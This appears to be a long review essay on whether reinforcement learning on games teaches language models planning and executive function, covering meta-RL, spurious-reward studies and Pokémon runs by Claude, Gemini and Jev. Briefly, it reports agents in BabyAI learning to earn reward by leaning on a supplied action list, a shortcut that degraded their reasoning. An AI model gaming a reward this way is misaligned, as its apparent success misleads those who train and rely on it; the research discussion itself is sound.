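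*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* comes closer, because the model has to keep and correct notes on what it has learned. A model trained on one game improved at the other as it revised its notes, even with its weights fixed. It scored only about three points lower on new layouts of the game it was trained on, so it had not just memorised boards.

But the comparison with the untrained model is uneven. The untrained model received the correct rules of Minesweeper and scored 25.8%. The Frozen Lake model had to discover them, but it also had a strategy guide that it kept improving during the test. Its 21-point advantage may come from the training, the guide or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have to let the untrained model write and revise a guide in the same way.

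### Whether a meaningless reward would do as well

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, made gains in Qwen models harder to interpret. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards for its answers to mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

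The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that the algorithm's limit on the size of each update amplifies habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that stronger models in general can improve when trained with random rewards.

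*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the second explanation, proposing that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning, which would be the mathematical equivalent of recalling a route. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found no overlap between its training problems and the listed sources of Qwen's training data. It argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

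*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and also found that the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models. Measuring from these artificially low scores makes any later improvement look bigger.

What a model learned before a training run affects the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from after another 5 billion tokens of text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed.

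Two of the game experiments tested whether the gains depended on the content of the game. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct Snake moves with random ones, the model scored 55.4% on CLEVR+, almost the same as before training, compared with 82.6% when it trained on correct moves. In *SPIRAL*, training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, produced smaller gains than self-play, even though the model learned to beat it 62.5% of the time. These results are good evidence that the content of the game mattered, and that Qwen models don't make the same gains under just any reward.

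These experiments do not show that other models would gain as much. The main results of the three experiments other than *SPIRAL* all come from Qwen models. In *SPIRAL*, the ordinary Llama model gained only 2.0 points from playing the games, compared with 1.1 from imitating them. Octothinker's larger gain suggests that a model's earlier training matters more than its family.

### What can get worse

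Training on a game can also harm other skills. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on Sokoban lowered the model's accuracy on BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, from 25.0% to 17.5%. Training on Tetris instead lowered it to 19.8%.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a failure very close to the one ChristianKl had in mind. The researchers trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Training usually improved performance in the other environments, though the size of the effect varied greatly between them. BabyAI, a simple grid world used for training, lists the available actions at every step. Agents trained there gradually came to depend on the list, and their reasoning over long tasks got worse. They could earn the reward without working out for themselves which actions were available. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct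 in one environment and then another, it also forgot some of what it had learned in the first.

Liu, Guan and colleagues found a less favourable pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their environments were Sokoban, WebShop, a household simulator called ALFWorld and a science laboratory called SciWorld. In preliminary experiments, as the model's score in the training environment rose, its scores in the others fell. The researchers therefore aimed mainly to limit these losses.

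Sokoban was one of the better training environments. Training on it led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld looks much more like SciWorld. Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the task takes. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so they tested the effect of information directly. When they added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw, its performance in other environments improved. They did not run a similar test for planning, so that part of the explanation is less well supported.

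Writing out its reasoning during training also helped the model keep its abilities in other environments, even when it didn't raise the training score. Someone who watched only that score might well turn the reasoning off to save time.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. The formula supports the second view, because anything with zero probability in the base model stays at zero. In practice, rare behaviour is almost as hard to reach. *SPIRAL* trained on about 51,000 samples per run, so a strategy that the base model tries once in a million games would have only a 5% chance of appearing during a run.

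Giving a model many attempts at a problem before training it on the game can show whether it can already find the solution. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training then raises its success rate to 60%, the model has become much more reliable at finding a solution it could already find.

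Yang Yue and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had enough attempts. They concluded that current RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Later that year, researchers at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* that models trained for much longer solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The scores from the game experiments are all single-attempt success rates, so they don't show whether training made existing solutions more likely or added new ones.

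Two failures in these experiments fit the first view. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored close to zero in SciWorld, and extensive RL did not change that, so Liu, Guan and colleagues had to show it expert demonstrations first. Wang and colleagues tried to train an agent that gave only its moves, without reasoning. Their algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same puzzle, but this agent's attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so there were no differences in reward to learn from.

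The two views differ less than they seem to. A long strategy can consist of steps that the base model can already take but would almost never combine. As training makes the first steps more common, the model reaches situations where it can practise the later ones. After many such rounds, it may carry out the whole strategy.

Training that only makes a model use an existing ability more often may be enough for someone who wants a more capable agent. In the invented example, a model that goes from checking its notes 5% of the time to 74% has no new ability, but it would be much less likely to spend hours walking in circles. The habit would still have to carry over to tasks outside the game that are long enough for the model to get stuck.

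## What training on many games adds

In the comments on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Carl Feynman replied to ChristianKl by proposing to replace Pokémon Red with a program that generates any number of similar worlds. He liked this type of game because a player who dies or gets stuck can go back and try again. He thought this would reward trial and error, long-term memory and changing a plan that isn't working, all of which language models were bad at. The worlds would not have to be fun or nice to look at, and simple language models could play the characters.

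His proposal combines training on different worlds with repeated attempts at the same world. A designer can use either without the other, and they reward different things.

### What each kind of variety removes

New levels of the same game make a memorized route useless, but as the CoinRun results showed, an agent can still rely on whatever the levels share.

An agent can reuse less of what it has learned about specific games when new games share only some of their rules. Suppose a program generates role-playing games in which badges matter only some of the time and water beats fire in only half of the games. The agent then has to find out what counts as progress by reading what the characters say or by trying things. It can still rely on the conventions of the genre, such as that a locked door has a key somewhere.

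A mixture of puzzles, shooting games and programming jobs removes those conventions too, and no single amount of thinking suits every task in it. ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on about 500 games and compares versions that reason more or less often. In the number puzzle 2048, the agent scored 445 without reasoning and 924 when it reasoned only occasionally. In the shooting game Doom, it scored 13.2 without reasoning, 11.5 with occasional reasoning and 7.2 when it reasoned most. Training for a high score in Doom alone would therefore discourage reasoning, while training on both games would favour an agent that can tell when reasoning helps.

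Even such a mixture usually leaves some things constant. Someone states the goal, a program can check whether the agent reached it, and the task ends fairly soon.

### How meta-reinforcement learning rewards exploration

If an agent sees each new world only once, it has little reason to learn from a failed attempt. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) changes this by rewarding a policy for learning each new task quickly from its own experience. Training repeats four steps:

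1. A program picks a task, such as a newly generated cave.
2. The agent makes several attempts at it. The cave returns to its starting state after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory.
3. The training algorithm adds up the rewards from all the attempts, so an action in the first attempt gets credit for a success in the third.
4. The program clears the agent's memory and picks a different task.

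If the returns from three attempts are g₁, g₂ and g₃, training tries to raise the average of

> G = g₁ + γ·g₂ + γ²·g₃

Here γ discounts later attempts instead of later steps.

Suppose a cave has ten ladders, and only one leads out. Climbing a ladder uses up an attempt. So does walking to a signpost that names the right ladder. Getting out earns 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.6, three policies would earn these average returns:

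| Policy | One known cave, one attempt | New caves, one attempt | New caves, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always climb ladder 4, the right one in the known cave | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Climb a ladder not yet tried | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.196 |
| Read the signpost, then climb the ladder it names | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the known cave, training would produce an agent that always climbs ladder 4. Allowing three attempts there would change nothing, because ladder 4 works the first time. Training on new caves with one attempt each would make ladder 4 no better than any other ladder, but it wouldn't reward remembering a failure, and it would penalize reading the signpost. Only training with both new caves and repeated attempts would reward exploring early and dropping an approach that has failed.

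To avoid a ladder that has already failed, the agent has to remember that it failed, resist climbing it again and switch to another. These abilities resemble the core executive functions of updating, inhibition and shifting, so meta-RL comes closer than ordinary RL to rewarding executive function itself.

But if every generated cave has a signpost, the agent can learn "read the signpost first" as a fixed habit, which is useless in a cave without one. A way of exploring can be as specific to the training caves as a memorized route. And if γ is below about 0.11, guessing a ladder immediately earns more reward than reading the signpost.

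### DeepMind's generated worlds

DeepMind had some success with RL on computer-generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment in which a program generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. DeepMind trained several generations of agents. Each generation learned partly from the best agent of the previous one, and the training tasks changed in response to what the agents could do. The resulting agents were competent across a wide range of held-out tasks, and with a little further training they also learned complex tasks outside that range.

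The Adaptive Agents Team's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added repeated attempts, which makes it the closest of these projects to Feynman's idea. Its agent, AdA, trained in XLand 2.0, where the rules also vary. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The program can hide such rules from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment. Some experiments use up objects that the agent needs, so it may have to wait for the next attempt to correct a mistake.

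XLand 2.0 has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and most random ones are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from. The team therefore compared the agent's score on each task with that of a policy that did nothing, and kept the task only if the scores met certain conditions. A second method kept an archive of the tasks the agent seemed to have the most to learn from. Both methods greatly improved the results. A generator of unlimited worlds therefore also needs a way to select those where the agent does badly but is still able to improve.

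After training, the team froze AdA's weights and gave it hand-designed tasks. AdA experimented in its early attempts, found a solution within minutes and then refined it, at a speed comparable to that of trained human players. In this environment, then, RL produced an agent that explores and revises its approach, without using a language model. A plain recurrent network could not adapt this way, so the result also depended on using a network that could look back over stored experience.

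AdA's tasks were very short, however. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and in training the agent had at most six attempts per task, a total of no more than 1,800 steps. The agent also received a description of its goal at every step, so it never had to remember what it was trying to do. Claude's notes had to last for tens of thousands of actions, and its worst mistake was a false belief about which goals it had already achieved.

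### Repeated attempts with a language model

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) applied a meta-RL method called LaMer to the language model Qwen3-4B. The model has up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection stays in the model's prompt, and the reward from the next attempt helps train the model to write reflections that lead to success. During testing the weights are fixed, so the model can improve between attempts only by using what it has seen and written.

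Ordinary RL used the same number of attempts for each update, but every attempt was separate. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The figures for ordinary RL are from the best of the four algorithms.

| Training | Sokoban, first attempt | Sokoban, within three | Minesweeper, first attempt | Minesweeper, within three | WebShop, first attempt | WebShop, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
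| None | 6.8 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The ordinary RL agent hardly benefited from trying again. It solved 52.0% of the Minesweeper boards on the first attempt and 55.1% within three. If its failures had been independent of one another, three attempts would have solved about 89%. It must have failed repeatedly on many of the same boards, much as Claude kept returning to the same wall. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary RL reduced the variety of the agents' action sequences more than LaMer did.

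LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop but was ahead by the second, as one would expect from an agent that uses early attempts partly to gather information. Reflection was not enough without training. The untrained model solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it wrote reflections, slightly fewer than when it did not.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could see of its earlier attempts. It solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles and 69.5% of Minesweeper boards when it saw only the record of its moves, and 56.4% and 80.5% when it saw only its reflections. It did slightly worse with both than with the reflections alone. Another comment in the LessWrong thread described Claude's missing skill as managing long-term memory, which includes forgetting minor things and noticing when a remembered conclusion is wrong. LaMer trains something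 like this on a small scale, since the agent is likely to miss its next reward if its reflection keeps the wrong lesson.

The researchers then made the games harder by adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper. Both types of agent solved fewer tasks, but LaMer stayed ahead at every difficulty. In the main tests, it had led by about 12 points in Sokoban and 19 in Minesweeper within three attempts. On the hardest versions, it led by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper, so much of its advantage in Minesweeper seems to have disappeared.

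In ALFWorld, a household simulator, agents were trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the untrained model succeeded 42.8% of the time, the ordinary RL agent 58.1% and LaMer 81.0%. On chores with two objects to put away, the figures were 21.2%, 36.0% and 50.2%. Ordinary RL also transferred, but less well. This is near transfer, because one training chore was heating an object, which is much like cooling one.

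None of these tests gave an agent a completely different game. An agent tested on harder Sokoban, for example, had already practised ordinary Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues claim only that LaMer generalises to harder versions of the same environment and to fairly similar ones.

### Agents trained on many commercial games

A commenter on Bradshaw's post wondered what would happen if someone trained an AI on a variety of video games and then gave it a new one, but didn't know whether anyone had tried this with language models. Google DeepMind and ByteDance had tried it by the end of 2025.

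For *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in ten environments, including the games No Man's Sky and Valheim. The training data came mostly from recordings of people playing, and the team then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse.

The team then tested the agent in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, another Viking survival game. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10% in each. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at a selection of the tasks about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft.

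SIMA 2 may be approaching the level of a first-time player, but the team warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly. Exploring well is much closer to executive function than playing quickly is, so similar scores could hide a large difference in executive function. The team also deliberately tested people while they were still beginners, a stage that lasted two or three tasks.

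It is also hard to tell how much of SIMA 2's ability came from the games. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so the training did teach the model something. Much of that may have been how to use a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 1 had also trained on many games, but without Gemini, and it could do little in ASKA beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. Training on many games was evidently not enough for SIMA 1, and Gemini's general knowledge probably explains much of SIMA 2's improvement over it.

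ASKA and Minecraft also have a lot in common with the training games. In all of them, players gather resources, use menus, build and fight. The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet, is less similar. SIMA 2 got through its first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out how to use an unfamiliar suction tool from the words on the screen. But a person was giving it instructions along the way, so the test is weak evidence about whether it could have kept track of its own goals.

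The team also had Gemini set tasks for the agent and grade videos of its attempts. Repeated training on a fixed set of ASKA tasks raised Gemini's scores for the agent above the pass mark on all of them. Because the agent practiced on ASKA itself, this doesn't show transfer from other games. Still, it weakens ChristianKl's objection that there are too few suitable games, because a model can turn one existing game into many tasks without anyone writing a reward for each.

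*Game-TARS* used far more variety, with over 20,000 hours of play, but the agent learned mostly by imitating people. It beat first-time human players in two of the four unfamiliar browser games the researchers tested it on. The games mainly tested quick reactions, and in two of them the researchers measured only 20 seconds of play. They also paused the games while the model thought, gave it the basic rules and counted its best result from at least five runs. In Doom, which was also new to it, the agent beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on nearly every map.

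The most useful result is that the agent's success rate in Minecraft, which was in the training data, rose from 42% to 65% when the researchers added 200 billion tokens (small units of text or image data) from other games. Training on other games therefore seems to help with Minecraft. But the added data increased both the amount and the variety of training, so the comparison can't show how much the variety contributed. It also doesn't show what RL on those games would have done, because an agent that imitates people copies their exploration instead of discovering that exploring improves its results.

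### Games compared with mathematics and code

ChristianKl proposed programming as an alternative to games. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared training on games, mathematics and code. Its collection of more than 360 game tasks shows each game as a grid of text symbols, with a key explaining them. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, including puzzles, dungeon exploration and arcade games, a second on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 programming problems.

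The average return on new instances of the same 100 game tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then tested all the models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. Each model had three attempts at each of 3,100 problems, with up to about 32,000 tokens per answer.

| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04 |
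| Programming | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

The game-trained model scored 7.4 points higher than the base model, which is a substantial gain. In a separate test with an 8,000-token limit, accuracy on questions that don't resemble games also rose, from 48.5% to 58.1%. Most of the single-game experiments with language models produced narrower results.

The lead over mathematics training is much less certain. It is only 1.2 points, and each type of training was run once, so another run could reverse the order. Mathematics led when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to show which was better. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, mathematics was very slightly ahead even at 32,000.

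Some of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. The base model reached the limit in 22.6% of its answers and the game-trained model in 6.5%, while the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The other two kinds of training also made the model reach the limit less often, so this doesn't explain why the three results differ.

The training conditions also favoured the games. The game tasks kept supplying new instances, but the mathematics and programming problems were fixed. At 32 problems per update, the model would have seen each of the 100 about once every three updates. The programming model also couldn't run the tests and revise its code, whereas the games let the model respond to the results of its actions. The comparison may therefore have measured the value of new problems and interaction as much as that of games. Programming training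 with new problems and repeated attempts could do better.

Reasoning Gym consists of separate questions, so it does not test whether a model can manage a goal over a long period. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the base and game-trained models on competition mathematics (MathArena) and on fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench), where a model could take up to 50 turns:

| Test | Before game training (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the change (points) |
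|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55 | 78.42 | −2.46 to +2.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60 | 7.20 | −4.80 to 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 7.99 | 8.85 | −1.56 to +3.30 |

None of the three scores clearly changed. Training on 100 games did not measurably help on SWE-bench, the test most like keeping a long job on course. But the model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, so it may be too weak at programming for better control to make a difference. The researchers did not report SWE-bench results for the programming-trained model, so we can't tell from the table whether ChristianKl's alternative would have worked better.

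Training on programming is still the safer way to get a better programming agent, because it needs only near transfer. Training on games would require far transfer, and the SWE-bench results show no sign of it. But the small gain in Reasoning Gym from training on programming is not evidence that code builds a more general ability than games do. Combining the two may also work well. Game-TARS's success rate in Minecraft rose further, from 65% to 72%, when ByteDance's researchers added general image and text data and recordings of agents working in other fields, including programming.

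### Where variety runs out

A large number of tasks can make a training collection sound more varied than it is. Shuffling 35 items among 35 hiding places in Pokémon Red would produce about 10⁴⁰ versions of the game, roughly as many as the tasks in XLand 2.0, but water would still beat fire in all of them. XLand's hidden rules make its tasks vary in more important ways, but all of them have the same kinds of objects, the same controls and the same general form of rule.

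A shared interface creates a similar problem. Training on many games is much easier when they all use text grids or a keyboard and mouse, but the agent can then improve at an unfamiliar game just by getting better at reading grids or moving the mouse. Creus Castanyer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their model on Reasoning Gym, which does not use their game interface. They left testing on entirely new GlyphBench games for later work, so their results do not show whether the model had become better at learning a new game.

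Adding tasks can also damage what a model already knows. The SIMA Team mixed Gemini's original training data with the game data to prevent this, yet SIMA 2 still scored 8.4% lower than the base model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, but losing nearly a fifth of the science score seems more serious, particularly if training on games is meant to make a model more capable in general. The order of training also matters. ByteDance's researchers first trained on one type of data after another, but this made the final agent worse, so they mixed all the data from the start.

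Meta-RL is also slow. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL, because the second attempt can't begin until the first has ended. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) describes a much simpler environment, based on XLand, that made it possible to train an agent for a trillion steps. The paper says this would not have been feasible with AdA.

These costs encourage researchers to use short tasks. GlyphBench, for example, limits its standard games to 512 steps. LaMer uses eight sets of up to three attempts for each task in an update. If the task were a single generated world and each attempt took about 35,000 actions, as Claude's three-badge run did, one update on that world would take up to 840,000 actions. That would cost up to about $25,000 at three cents an action, the rate implied by the earlier estimate for getting Claude through Mt. Moon. Smaller models are much cheaper, but training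 would need many worlds and many updates. This makes the long games that most need an agent to manage its memory and reconsider its goals the hardest to supply in large numbers.

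## Who does the planning when an AI system finishes Pokémon

Several general models have finished a whole Pokémon game, although training on large numbers of very long games is still expensive. A finished run can draw on the model's general ability, what the model has read about the game, the harness, and any training on the game itself. Finishing the game doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

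The contributions also don't simply add up, because one may be useless without another. A guide that gives a door's location won't help a model that can't recognise doors. The most informative cases are those where one contribution changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

### Jev and its coach

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that cannot write a plan. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Jev makes decisions for other software. A developer defines the decision, and Jev returns an answer with a probability, but no text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One Model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement, and expects language models to keep doing the slower reasoning.

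Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building AI agents, connected the AI decision model Jev to Pokémon Red through a harness. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Jev reached the Hall of Fame, the game's ending, on 23 September, after less than a week. The harness gave Jev a list of possible actions with some facts about them, and Jev picked one without ever seeing the screen.

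Meanwhile, Claude Opus 5, a language model, read the game log and changed the options or their wording when Jev got stuck. It also cut the text that Jev received by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. Boyd and viewers of the livestream helped too, and the viewers' better tips were added to the list of options.

The harness's changelog has 474 entries, most of which describe a failure and the change that followed. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder in a cave 124 times in ten minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repeated similar loops in Mt. Moon, often for hours with nothing to stop it, but Jev had a coach that noticed the loop and changed something. Opus 5 and the people watching therefore did much of the work of dropping a failed approach and finding another. They also stored what they learned in the harness, so the whole system could get better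 at Pokémon Red without any change to Jev.

Christian Mathiesen, a developer at the software company Frigade, built a different harness for Jev that read the game's memory and listed the legal options for Jev to choose from. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. Mathiesen admits in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide", although the line leads into an advertisement for Frigade's own guides to software. Tom's Hardware reports a finish only for Boyd's run.

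A list of options can help a player greatly by reducing the number of choices it has to get right. Suppose a player picks the right button 90% of the time and a door is 40 presses away. The chance of getting there without a mistake is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If a harness offers "go to the door" as one option and does the walking, the player has to choose correctly only once, so the chance is 90%. Players can usually correct a wrong press, so the real difference is smaller, but the harness still removes most of the opportunities to get lost.

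Jev's judgement can be poor even when the decision is simple. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave it a straight and told it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush and so beat the straight. All five times, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything. This was only one hand, and Jev may be better at choosing where to walk. Testing a program that picked at random from Boyd's options would show how much Jev's choices mattered, but nobody has reported trying this.

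### The map and the helpers that Gemini had

Language models had to do much more in their own runs, but they also had help from a harness, which *Research Notes* describes as a way to "paper over things like lack of long-term context, executive function".

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after 813 hours and 106,505 cycles of observing, reasoning and acting. Its harness, the software that connected it to the game, kept a map that filled in as the character explored and supplied data on which squares the character could walk on. Gemini could also call separate copies of itself, with prepared instructions, to find paths and solve boulder puzzles.

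In harnesses of this type, the prompt told the model to explore almost everything before doing anything else, so the model always had a good map to work from. This advice helps a great deal in Pokémon, where Claude could search for days for an entrance 30 squares away without walking that far, but a person had worked it out by watching models fail.

After criticism of the elaborate harness, its developer ran Gemini models with weaker harnesses. By about March 2026, one of these models had finished Blue without the small map, the prepared helpers or the data on walkable squares. A person had supplied the pathfinding in 2025, but this model had to realise that it needed pathfinding and write the Python programs itself. The models had also improved, so the runs don't show how much of the original success came from the harness. They do show that a later model could do part of what the harness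 had done.

Comparisons between companies are worse, because the model, the game and the harness can all differ. All three differed when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game than Blue, in 9,454 reasoning steps and 108 hours, less than a tenth of the steps Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed for Blue. Nobody had run complete games by all the main models on one harness, partly because each of the three main harness developers got free use of only one company's models.

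Descriptions of a harness can be misleading too. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* examined nine of the better-known open-source harnesses. Some of those advertised as using only the screen also read coordinates from the game's memory every turn. In one, the model never received the screenshot. Just one of the nine gave the model only screenshots, and that one kept no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

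### Claude's slow progress through Red

Claude's harness was always simpler than Gemini's, and Claude took a year longer to finish the game. Four later models got stuck at about the same points in the story as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they reached them faster. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first to get past them.

Opus 4.5 was much better at keeping notes than earlier models, which had written plenty but only sometimes read them. Once it had written down a way through a place, it could usually repeat the route. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* quotes a comparison that Anthropic published for two other models. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files of notes, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders,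 including one of lessons from its own failures.

Opus 4.5 was also quicker to notice that events were repeating, but it could still get badly stuck. It correctly identified that it needed the move Cut to enter the fourth gym, but it spent about 8,000 steps circling the building and trying to cut through the roof. Eventually it gave up and played another part of the game. When it came back 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately found the small tree it had to cut.

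Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps to get through Silph Co., an office building where a key card lies on the floor. That was more than the whole run up to that point. The model was treating items on the ground as worthless, and it often missed the card or mistook it for a person. It later searched the Safari Zone methodically in only 8,000 steps, but a mansion after that took 112,000, because it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers and recorded its mistakes as facts. Its notes made it more effective, but errors in them could mislead it for weeks.

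Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps and was then stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 got through and finished the game in May 2026. People who had watched all three runs did not think 4.7 was much more intelligent than the other two. They thought it won because several modest improvements added up. Hershey, who built the project, had told Engadget in 2025 that Claude might get a little better at a "tiny set of skills", beat the game, and leave it less interesting as a test.

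Opus 4.7 was better at abandoning an approach that wasn't working, which helped within puzzles. But it also left whole caves when they became difficult, even when everything it needed was inside, and wasted many steps walking between unfinished tasks. For example, it left Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, to fetch Flash, a move human players need to see the walls, even though the harness already showed it where the character could walk. Switching is one of the core executive functions, and a model can evidently do it too much as well as too little.

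### The switch on the floor of Victory Road

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did not seem to see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved one puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many squares for this, and the model became uncertain whether there was a switch. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished. The obvious explanation is that the earlier models planned well enough and only needed better vision.

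One viewer who followed the runs closely disagreed, reporting that Opus 4.6 could tell the switch looked different from the rest of the floor and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch. More often it mistook the switch for decoration or for an item, and it tended to ignore items. It also rarely looked for an unusual square before it started pushing. It once wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped with the next puzzles, but later deleted the note while tidying its files.

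If this account is right, the failure was partly due to poor strategy and memory. A player who needs to find a switch and sees one square that looks different from the rest should test that square first. But a model with blurry vision sees odd-looking squares everywhere, so ignoring most of them may be sensible. Better vision also makes planning easier, because the model has fewer false possibilities to keep track of.

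Better vision did not remove the difficulty either. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the switch's position in both its notes and its saved screenshots, and had identified that the switch was to the left. It still took nearly a day to find the solution, which was to keep pushing the boulder left. The last obstacle in the game therefore tested vision and planning together, so getting past it does not measure either one separately.

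### What changed besides the model

The harness changed between versions of Claude. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. The zoom was probably meant for the switches, though Opus 4.7 could see them without it. The saved screenshots helped at least once, when the model used one to identify a town's Pokémon Center.

Opus 4.7 could also queue longer sequences of button presses in a single step, which makes its step count look better than those of earlier models. One viewer thought it had probably needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Longer sequences may also have suited this model in particular, because a weaker one might have made more mistakes before looking at the screen again.

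Other changes weakened the harness. Hershey removed the critic that commented on Claude's play, along with some hints about what was on the screen and some general advice in the prompt. Nobody has tested the older models with the new harness, because a full run takes too long and costs too much.

Luck also played a part. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave, when they were confused. In Victory Road, using it would have reset the boulder puzzles. By chance, Opus 4.7 had no Pokémon that could learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. The model might have finished the game even with Dig, since its notes let it solve the same puzzles again quickly, but one run isn't enough to tell how much time it saved by not having the move.

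### Fable 5 and the walkthrough it remembered

A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red with more detailed graphics, using a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received screenshots but no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. If the description is accurate, the harness could have done little of the planning. But without a published protocol, outsiders cannot check how minimal the harness was.

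In July 2026 the blogger who had examined the nine harnesses attempted a partial replication, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the record of what had happened. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and was on the road towards Mt. Moon when the run stopped at 2,000 turns.

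The blogger then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to go to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak. The parcel did not appear in the game until turn 219. The game was a Chinese fan translation, yet the model's notes and reasoning used English names for towns and characters whose names appeared on screen only in Chinese.

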